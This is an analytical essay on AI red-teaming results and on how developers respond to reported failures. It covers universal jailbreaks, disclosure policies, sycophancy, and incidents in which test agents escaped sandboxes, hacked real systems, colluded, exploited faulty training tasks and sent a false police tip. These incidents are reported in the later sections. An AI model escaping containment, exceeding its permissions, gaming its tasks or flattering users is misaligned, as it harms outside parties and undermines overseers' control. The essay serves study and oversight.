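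Timm and colleagues mostly adapted published attacks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of the best-known ones. A company that retests only with the original message could therefore mark a finding as fixed too early. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) suggests recording the class of attack and each specific attack as separate weaknesses. The company could then mark one attack as fixed without implying that it had fixed the whole class.

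A model's tendency is much harder to confirm as fixed. Testers can show that it remains, but their only evidence that it has gone is that many different approaches failed to trigger it.

### Why testers can succeed after a real repair

Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 tries. If the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance that a single try works and n is the number of tries. Someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If a repair makes the attack ten times less likely to work, that chance falls to about 10 percent.

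But a tester who can make 10,000 tries again has a 63 percent chance of success and will probably report that the attack still works. Both that report and the developer's claim to have made the attack ten times harder would be true.

Banning accounts can help as much without changing p. If the developer stops an attacker after ten tries, the attacker's chance of success is only about 1 percent, even without the other repair. That chance rises again if the attacker can keep opening new accounts.

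Real tries aren't independent. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and may succeed sooner than the formula predicts, while a model may refuse some requests every time. The formula still shows why a success rate means little without the number of tries. In the UK institute's May 2024 tests, four models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100 percent of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. But the researchers tried the same attacks five times in a row. If one success in five counted and the tries were independent, a 37 percent chance on each try would produce a 90 percent result.

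### The UK institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute published its first overall results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, after studying more than 30 AI systems in two years. The institute's testers reported finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, for every system they attacked. The answers they got with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

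The effort needed to break a system varied widely. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse, including weapons. An expert broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took a new attack and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

This is good evidence that safeguards can improve, but it isn't a clean retest. The institute didn't name the two systems or say whether they came from the same company. The times recorded also depend on how quickly an expert happened to have the right idea, so another expert might have found a ratio of 20 or 80. The change in the kind of attack is more convincing than the exact ratio, because far fewer people can invent an attack than copy a public one.

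The institute attributed the progress to additional layers of safeguards and to companies working harder to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Progress was much weaker outside biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, said jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

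More capable models weren't reliably safer. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

The institute had not published a second edition of these results by late November 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a newer test, in which the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then the newest version of ChatGPT. Six hours would be a big improvement on 10 minutes if this test was similar to the earlier ones outside biology, but the requests may have been quite different.

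Attackers have improved too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation could reduce the hours an expert needs even if the safeguards stay just as strong, so it is risky to compare expert hours over several years.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI avoided part of that problem by using the same attacks on every model. Its testers started with 67 building blocks, most adapted from public sources, which could be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The testers used these attacks to request help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and with cyberattacks.

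Each attack started with eight harmful requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, it moved on to 24 different requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, to the full set of 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the full set in any one domain.

| Model | Developer | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
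|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The cost of finding a working attack is roughly the price of testing one attack divided by the share of attacks that work. About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, so an attacker wouldn't have to test many. Finding one for cyberattacks alone would cost $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

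These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. A model with a higher price per request could also look harder to break than it is. Price differences can't explain the main result, though, because the number of successful attacks doesn't depend on price.

The $14,000 figure is a minimum, since FAR.AI found no attack that worked on the two stronger models. Even with no successes in 1,000 random attacks, up to about 0.4 percent of all possible attacks could still work. Out of 100 million possible combinations, that would be several hundred thousand working attacks.

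FAR.AI used software to grade the answers and checked it against human judgments of 600 responses. The software wrongly counted about 2 percent of the failed attacks as successes and missed about 24 percent of the real successes, so the counts for Gemini and Grok are more likely to be too low than too high. But FAR.AI didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so a universal jailbreak in its results didn't necessarily produce working instructions for a weapon.

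Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, objected that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. That is a fair criticism of the counts. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since proposed grading jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Such grades would help a company decide what to fix first, but they are unlikely to make Gemini's result look good, because almost half of the 500 were attacks by the expert that worked widely enough to count as universal.

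### Tests of later versions

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 two weeks before Grok 4.5, so comparing the results gives a small retest. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did the same or worse.

The improvement in biology is unlikely to be luck, and SpaceXAI probably made it without FAR.AI's help, since FAR.AI had not yet published its findings. But the 75 percent cut-off may exaggerate the improvement. An attack counted only if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests, so a repair that reduced its successes from 54 to 53 would remove it from the results but leave it almost as useful.

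The cut-off also makes it hard to see progress in the strongest models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in the earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so these attacks can't show whether the companies' newer models are safer.

A new model version can also undo earlier safety improvements. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* repeated a test of whether models would try to talk users into extremely harmful beliefs or acts. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10 percent of the time, continuing an improvement over earlier versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been getting better, but Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused. Google may have weakened the refusals by accident while changing something else. The result shows that developers need to repeat old tests on every new version.

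In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak for an earlier model from the Chinese company DeepSeek worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded at least 98 percent of the time in every domain tested. The case resembles that of the sellers of radioactive material who kept accepting altered licences, except that DeepSeek could have checked for the weakness in minutes.

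More recent tests still show large differences between companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs the same safeguard tests on each new release and has results for 54 models. In November 2026 it estimated that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7 percent chance of succeeding with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4 percent chance with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once with the Google model and a 51 percent chance with the OpenAI model. The OpenAI model is clearly safer against someone who gives up quickly, but a patient attacker might get help from either.

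### Are weak safeguards a choice?

When FAR.AI announced its results, it wrote that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." It argued that every weakness its testers found belonged to a known class of attack, and that other companies were already using defences against each class. If so, Google and SpaceXAI could have prevented most of these failures without a scientific breakthrough.

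Sinha and colleagues are less hopeful about repairs, arguing that some AI weaknesses can't be patched the way ordinary software can. For example, researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to a picture can make an AI system misidentify it, but they have made little progress in preventing this.

Ordinary computing has a few weaknesses like this too. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the system that directs traffic across the internet is insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know about and add other protections to make new ones harder. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI.

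The four-model comparison tested four companies' models against the same attacks, and two of the companies stopped every one. This supports FAR.AI's claim about known attacks, as does the UK institute's finding that safeguards depend more on effort than on capability.

The institute's other results support Sinha and colleagues. Its experts eventually broke every system they tried, including systems with several layers of protection. Its automated method also adapts to the model's responses, and FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks of that kind. The perfect scores of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't show that either model could withstand the strongest attacks.

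Both sides can therefore be right, because a company can choose to stop the attacks that are already public but probably can't choose to have a model that nobody can break. Both also recommend several layers of defence. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the comparison, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, used to doubt that effective defences were possible. He now thinks careful deployment can contain the risk of terrible misuse, which is a more modest goal than eliminating the weakness.

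Calling security a choice also leaves out its effect on legitimate users. A stricter filter blocks more harmless requests, just as a more suspicious screener stops more harmless bags. The UK institute suggests that topics with few legitimate uses may be easier to protect, which could help explain why biology has better safeguards than hacking. People who defend networks often need to know how attacks work. All 360 requests in FAR.AI's main test were harmful, so the results don't show how often the two strongest models refuse legitimate requests. Still, a company that accepts weaker safeguards to avoid such refusals should be able to say so and give its figures.

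The argument that some weaknesses can't be patched is strongest for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't repair their copies, and users can switch off the filters. Gleave hopes to protect such models by leaving dangerous material out of their training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked well on open models of proteins, but that further training might undo the protection.

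### How these tests compare with airport tests

The institute's record of breaking every system isn't directly comparable to the 2015 airport tests, in which screeners missed about 95 percent of the items. The airport figure is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, whereas the institute counted a system as broken once its experts had found one reliable attack, however many others had failed. By that standard, an airport would fail if screeners always missed items in one hiding place, even if they caught everything else.

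AI testers can run far more tests than airport testers can. To be 95 percent confident that a jailbreak works less than once in 10,000 tries, they need about 30,000 attempts in a row to fail. No airport could run that many tests, but FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models it tested.

AI tests have problems similar to a colleague tipping off a screener, though nobody can warn a model in the same way. Models can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use, according to the UK institute, and might then behave more cautiously. Developers could also train a model on published test questions, which would raise its score without making it much safer when it receives other requests. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason.

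AI test results also go out of date faster. A security checkpoint may use the same scanners for years, but FAR.AI had a new version of Grok to test after two weeks. Until someone repeats the test, a good result is only weak evidence about the next version.

Repeated tests are easy to compare only if the attacks stay the same, but real attackers keep inventing new ones. A company therefore has to test against both old and new attacks. The choice of attacks can also make a safeguard look better than it is. The UK institute warned in November 2026 that this can happen in tests of the monitors that watch AI systems, much as the FAA's choice of test objects made its screeners look better in 1999.

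*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether AI safeguards work or to compare them between models. An AI company can therefore choose the measure that makes its latest fix look best.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that companies need to track, prioritize and fix the problems that red teams find, then check that the fixes cause no new ones. Otherwise, they write, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". TSA's experience supports their argument, since its testers ran thousands of tests before the agency had a system for tracking their recommendations.

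Outside testers also have different powers. FAR.AI could test released models through the services companies sell to customers, much as an undercover investigator can buy a plane ticket, but testing a model before its release requires the company's cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK institute has no legal power to demand access and depends on the companies' goodwill. A company that dislikes the results could refuse to share its next model, whereas TSA can't keep the inspector general's testers out of its airports.

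## What AI developers do with failures reported to them

When someone reports a jailbreak, only the developer can retrain the model or change its filters, and the public record of what developers do next is incomplete. In a 2025 survey, more than a third of AI companies had no channel for reporting flaws, and few welcomed reports of jailbreaks. In the best-documented cases, companies acted within days or weeks of recognising a serious failure, but some had already known about part of the problem. None of these companies has published the share of reported failures that it fixed.

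### What companies agree to hear about

A company that wants outsiders to report flaws usually publishes a disclosure policy, which gives an address for reports and describes which flaws count. Some also pay for valid reports through bug bounties. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for such policies at 264 companies that make AI products, taken from lists by the market-research firm Gartner. They searched bug-bounty platforms, the companies' websites and the wider web.

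Researchers found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36 percent. About 40 percent paid for reports, and 16 percent accepted them without paying. The remaining 21 companies gave little more than a contact address.

Only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that make their own models, about half mentioned them and only 8 percent had no reporting channel, compared with 68 percent of companies that make data-science platforms. The overall figures therefore poorly represent the companies behind the leading models.

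Even companies with a policy often refused the kind of report that AI red teams produce. Three of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. Harmful output was in scope in ten of its 22 mentions, and false statements by the model were in scope in one of seven. Companies accepted reports of flaws that resemble ordinary software flaws much more often. For example, every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it.

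The companies gave several reasons. Google argued in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible. OpenAI described model safety problems in its policy as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Meta excluded some problems because nobody could reproduce them consistently. Eight companies wanted clearer evidence of harm.

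Google's first argument is reasonable when a user tricks a chatbot into being rude to them, but much weaker when the chatbot explains how to make a weapon, because the victims would be other people. OpenAI had a better point, since jailbreaks rarely have a simple fix. But that is a reason to handle such reports differently, and some companies do. Google runs a separate programme for abuse risks, Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI was one of eight companies that took AI reports through another channel without paying for them.

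### Why a policy's scope is not a repair rate

A company can fix flaws that its policy doesn't cover. When Piao and colleagues checked, the policy of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, didn't mention AI flaws. Yet Cursor had fixed one that let attackers run programs on a user's computer by hiding instructions in text the AI read. Companies can also invite reports and then ignore them. In an earlier study that Piao and colleagues cite, researchers told the makers of several commercial language systems that invisible characters could mislead their products. The researchers received little response, and most of the makers had not fixed the flaw by publication.

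A repair rate needs information that a policy doesn't contain:

repair rate = valid findings that a retest shows to be fixed / all valid findings reported

A company that welcomes jailbreak reports can still fix a smaller share of them than one that excludes them from its bounty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first company receives 200 valid reports and fixes 20 (10 percent), while the second receives 30 by email and fixes 24 (80 percent).

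About 65 percent of the policies that mention AI gave a timetable for responding to reports, compared with 31 percent of the others, but a response can be just an acknowledgement. The survey could not cover private bounty programmes or internal testing. It also ended in August 2025, when companies were revising their policies quickly.

### A flattering model, withdrawn after three days

OpenAI withdrew one faulty model in less time than most agencies take to name someone to lead a repair. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

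Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, the automated tests it did run looked good, and users in a trial liked the new version. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

The testers' doubts were vague, and a company can't hold back every model whose tone someone finds odd. But OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples and measured how often the model behaved that way. Users' approval, like TSA's waiting-time scores, rewarded something other than safety, and relying on it was especially risky here because people tend to like flattery.

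OpenAI said it would give testers' doubts more weight, test for flattery and treat it as a reason to block a release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change its training to steer the model away from flattery. OpenAI withdrew the faulty version, which is harder for an airport to do with a badly designed checkpoint, but it still needed the new tests to show whether the next model would flatter less.

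Speed mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Even a failure that lasted three days could reach more people than pass through an American checkpoint in months.

### Reports from government testers

Developers have also fixed flaws that government testers reported privately. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that the UK AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI said some reports led to engineering fixes and others to further training of its filters.

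In the same account, OpenAI said that CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, had found a flaw that would let an attacker take control of a session with ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web for its user. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day.

These cases show that a developer can respond quickly when competent testers bring it a specific finding. The flaw that took a day to fix was partly an ordinary software bug, which probably made it easier to repair than a model's tendency to discuss weapons. OpenAI didn't report how many of the dozen or so findings it had fixed, so the repair rate is unknown even in this favourable example.

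The UK institute has also credited developers with fixing universal jailbreaks quickly. This supports OpenAI's account, though the institute depends on the companies for early access to their models.

### OpenAI's agents and the question of warning

In a more serious failure in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack computer systems. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves.

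METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. These are the state's allegations and don't establish what OpenAI knew.

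The agents escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That the flaw was unknown is a better defense against the criticism that OpenAI should have fixed it than against the criticism that OpenAI should have expected capable agents to look for a way out. A developer can monitor for escape attempts without knowing in advance which flaw the agents will use.

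The best evidence for California would be an internal report from before July that described agents probing their test environment, followed by a decision to change nothing. The attack would then be a known problem left unfixed, like the covert-test findings that agencies knew about and did not act on. Without such a report, the attack would be a new failure, and the useful evidence would be what OpenAI changed afterwards.

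OpenAI's decision to disclose the attack had one clear benefit. It led Anthropic to look for similar failures in its own tests.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed the unauthorised access.

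Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some records, which the company found in August while collecting files for METR. Those records contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to check more closely, and Claude found the same four cases and no others as serious.

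The first search missed a failure that was already seven months old, and Anthropic discovered it only because an outsider was about to read the files. The second search was much broader, but it relied on a Claude model to assess the records, so it could have missed problems the model didn't detect.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate failure on 4 August. It was testing Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off and internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Besides reporting the problem with the model, the institute has since changed its own procedure and no longer provides internet access as standard in such tests.

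### Repairs to the test and repairs to the model

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and added protections before resuming them. In its August post, the company said it had relied largely on one layer of defence and listed the changes. A new monitor checks for escape attempts and, if it finds one, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to better-isolated systems and asked outside testers to check before each evaluation that the internet was cut off.

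These repairs respond directly to the failure. They should be easy to retest, because Anthropic can tell a model to try to escape and count how often the monitor misses the attempts. That miss rate would be much better evidence of whether the monitor works than the announcement of it.

The models' behaviour is harder to repair. Anthropic found that the models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models, so these weaknesses were partly known. A developer that knows a model can be reckless can't necessarily predict when it will do damage, but has a strong reason not to rely on one layer of defence.

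Clearer warnings to the model might not be enough. Anthropic altered the record of one incident to make it more obvious that the systems were real, and Mythos 5 still attacked them while acknowledging that harm was more likely. Anthropic also stressed that the models had tried to stop in some of the original cases, and that they never hid what they had done.

Anthropic suspects that faulty training tasks contributed to the July cases. Models are rewarded in training for succeeding at tasks, so a task with a loophole can teach a model to cheat. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models did not misbehave as much. The experiment suggests that such tasks can cause serious misbehaviour,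 but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the July cases.

Anthropic had known about the faulty tasks for months. By spring 2026 it was producing new tasks faster than its staff could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use. It restored the flagged tasks only after someone had fixed them. Anthropic halted part of its own production to reduce a backlog, and the airport record rarely contains a repair that disruptive.

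Some faulty tasks stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct software warnings as false alarms. Anthropic responded by making warnings harder to dismiss, so reviewers will spend more time on actual false alarms.

### The false tip to the police

In October Anthropic disclosed a different group of failures. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and bypassing limits on data access. The company judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact". It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House.

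In the best-known case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to make up tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip suggesting it had seen someone near the scene. The instructions banned logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

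The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The harm was small only because the website's spam filter worked. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for the delay.

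The tip shows how narrow Anthropic's August repairs were. They were aimed mainly at models that escaped from a closed environment, while this model had permission to use the web and misused it. The tip doesn't show that the repairs failed, because the model sent it before the company made them. But a developer that repairs only the last failure can miss a different one.

Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It will restore access once it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely.

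Switching off access removes the danger immediately but makes the tests less realistic. The condition for restoring access is also sensible, since it requires monitors that work rather than just a written plan. But Anthropic will decide what counts as reliable. An outside evaluator could make that decision more credible by planting similar actions in the tests and publishing how many the monitors missed.

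### Evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026 some outside evaluators could do such checks. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain confidential information.

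Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

METR also used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

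Redactions do less damage here than the secrecy that kept auditors from discussing the 2025 shoe-screening finding with TSA, because Anthropic's staff can read everything METR found and so have what they need to fix the problems. But the public can't check METR's reasoning and has to rely on its judgement.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this judgement is a weak safeguard. METR has few people for the job. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Most importantly, Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks don't have the power to remove their supervisors.

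The objection about authority is the strongest of these. METR can report that a weakness remains but can't order a repair, the same limit that GAO and the inspector general faced at TSA. The objection about independence is fair too, though METR's published disagreement is some evidence against it. Without the prospect of an outside reader, Anthropic might not have found the January break-in.

OpenAI made similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assesses an agreed part of the company's work and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could be useful while the company repairs a dangerous flaw, as in ordinary software, but only if it has an end date.

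If companies let them, embedded evaluators could check whether reported failures had been fixed. They could take the full list of reported failures, choose some that the company had marked as fixed, and repeat the original attacks and close variants. METR's two November reports instead covered the risks of AI speeding up AI research.

### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. The laws mostly require companies to publish plans and report serious incidents, and none directly requires a developer to fix a reported weakness by a deadline.

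California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

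Most red-team findings fall outside the duty to report. Under the California law, a critical safety incident generally involves deaths, injuries or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The weakness a tester finds by getting a model to describe part of a weapon probably doesn't count as an incident. The false police tip almost certainly wouldn't qualify either.

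The California law can still lead to repairs indirectly, because a developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If a developer promises in its framework to fix serious jailbreaks within 30 days and retest them, the state could penalise it for failing to. That gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less. A regulator that sets the standard itself, as the NRC does for nuclear plants, avoids this problem.

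Illinois's audits may add the most, depending on what the auditors examine. They could rerun a sample of old attacks to see how many still work. But if they check only that a company has a process for handling findings, they could approve one that works badly, as DHS's auditors did when they closed recommendations because the paperwork was adequate.

### Which cases become public

Neither company accounts nor lawsuits give a fair sample of what happens to reported failures. Companies usually choose which repairs to describe, and they have good reason to choose successes. Lawsuits bring out other cases, but lawyers look for documents that make a company look careless.

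New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit against Meta made public some internal tests in which Meta's chatbots had failed to follow the company's own rules. Meta replied that it had not launched the tested product because of those results. If that is true, the safety process worked, even though the failures look terrible. The test results alone are not enough to confirm this without a record of what Meta decided next.

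Public cases could give a misleading picture of how often developers fix the failures reported to them. Suppose a developer receives 100 valid findings and fixes 50, a repair rate of 50 percent. On its website, it describes 20 of those repairs and admits to two failures it hasn't fixed. Someone who reads only the website will see 20 repairs in 22 cases, a rate of 91 percent. If a lawsuit then reveals ten more unfixed failures, someone who reads only the court papers will see a rate of zero.

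Some disclosures don't fit this pattern. Anthropic published embarrassing details, including that a search had missed a break-in and that reviewers had dismissed valid warnings. OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026, according to Fortune. These reports are more useful than a list of successes, but the companies decided which cases to include and how to describe them. Some of the cases would have been hard to keep quiet once the people affected knew.

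Public collections of AI failures don't track repairs either. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of failures from journalists, researchers and the public, and held 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024. Piao and colleagues warn that it favours newsworthy cases and may miss flaws that a company fixes quietly. The database records real-world incidents, and most jailbreaks that testers report never cause one.

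For each serious finding, a register would need only the date of the report, the kind of harm, the developer's decision and the result of the latest retest, so it could leave out the attack itself. GAO publishes the status of its recommendations in much this way, but no public register does so for AI findings.
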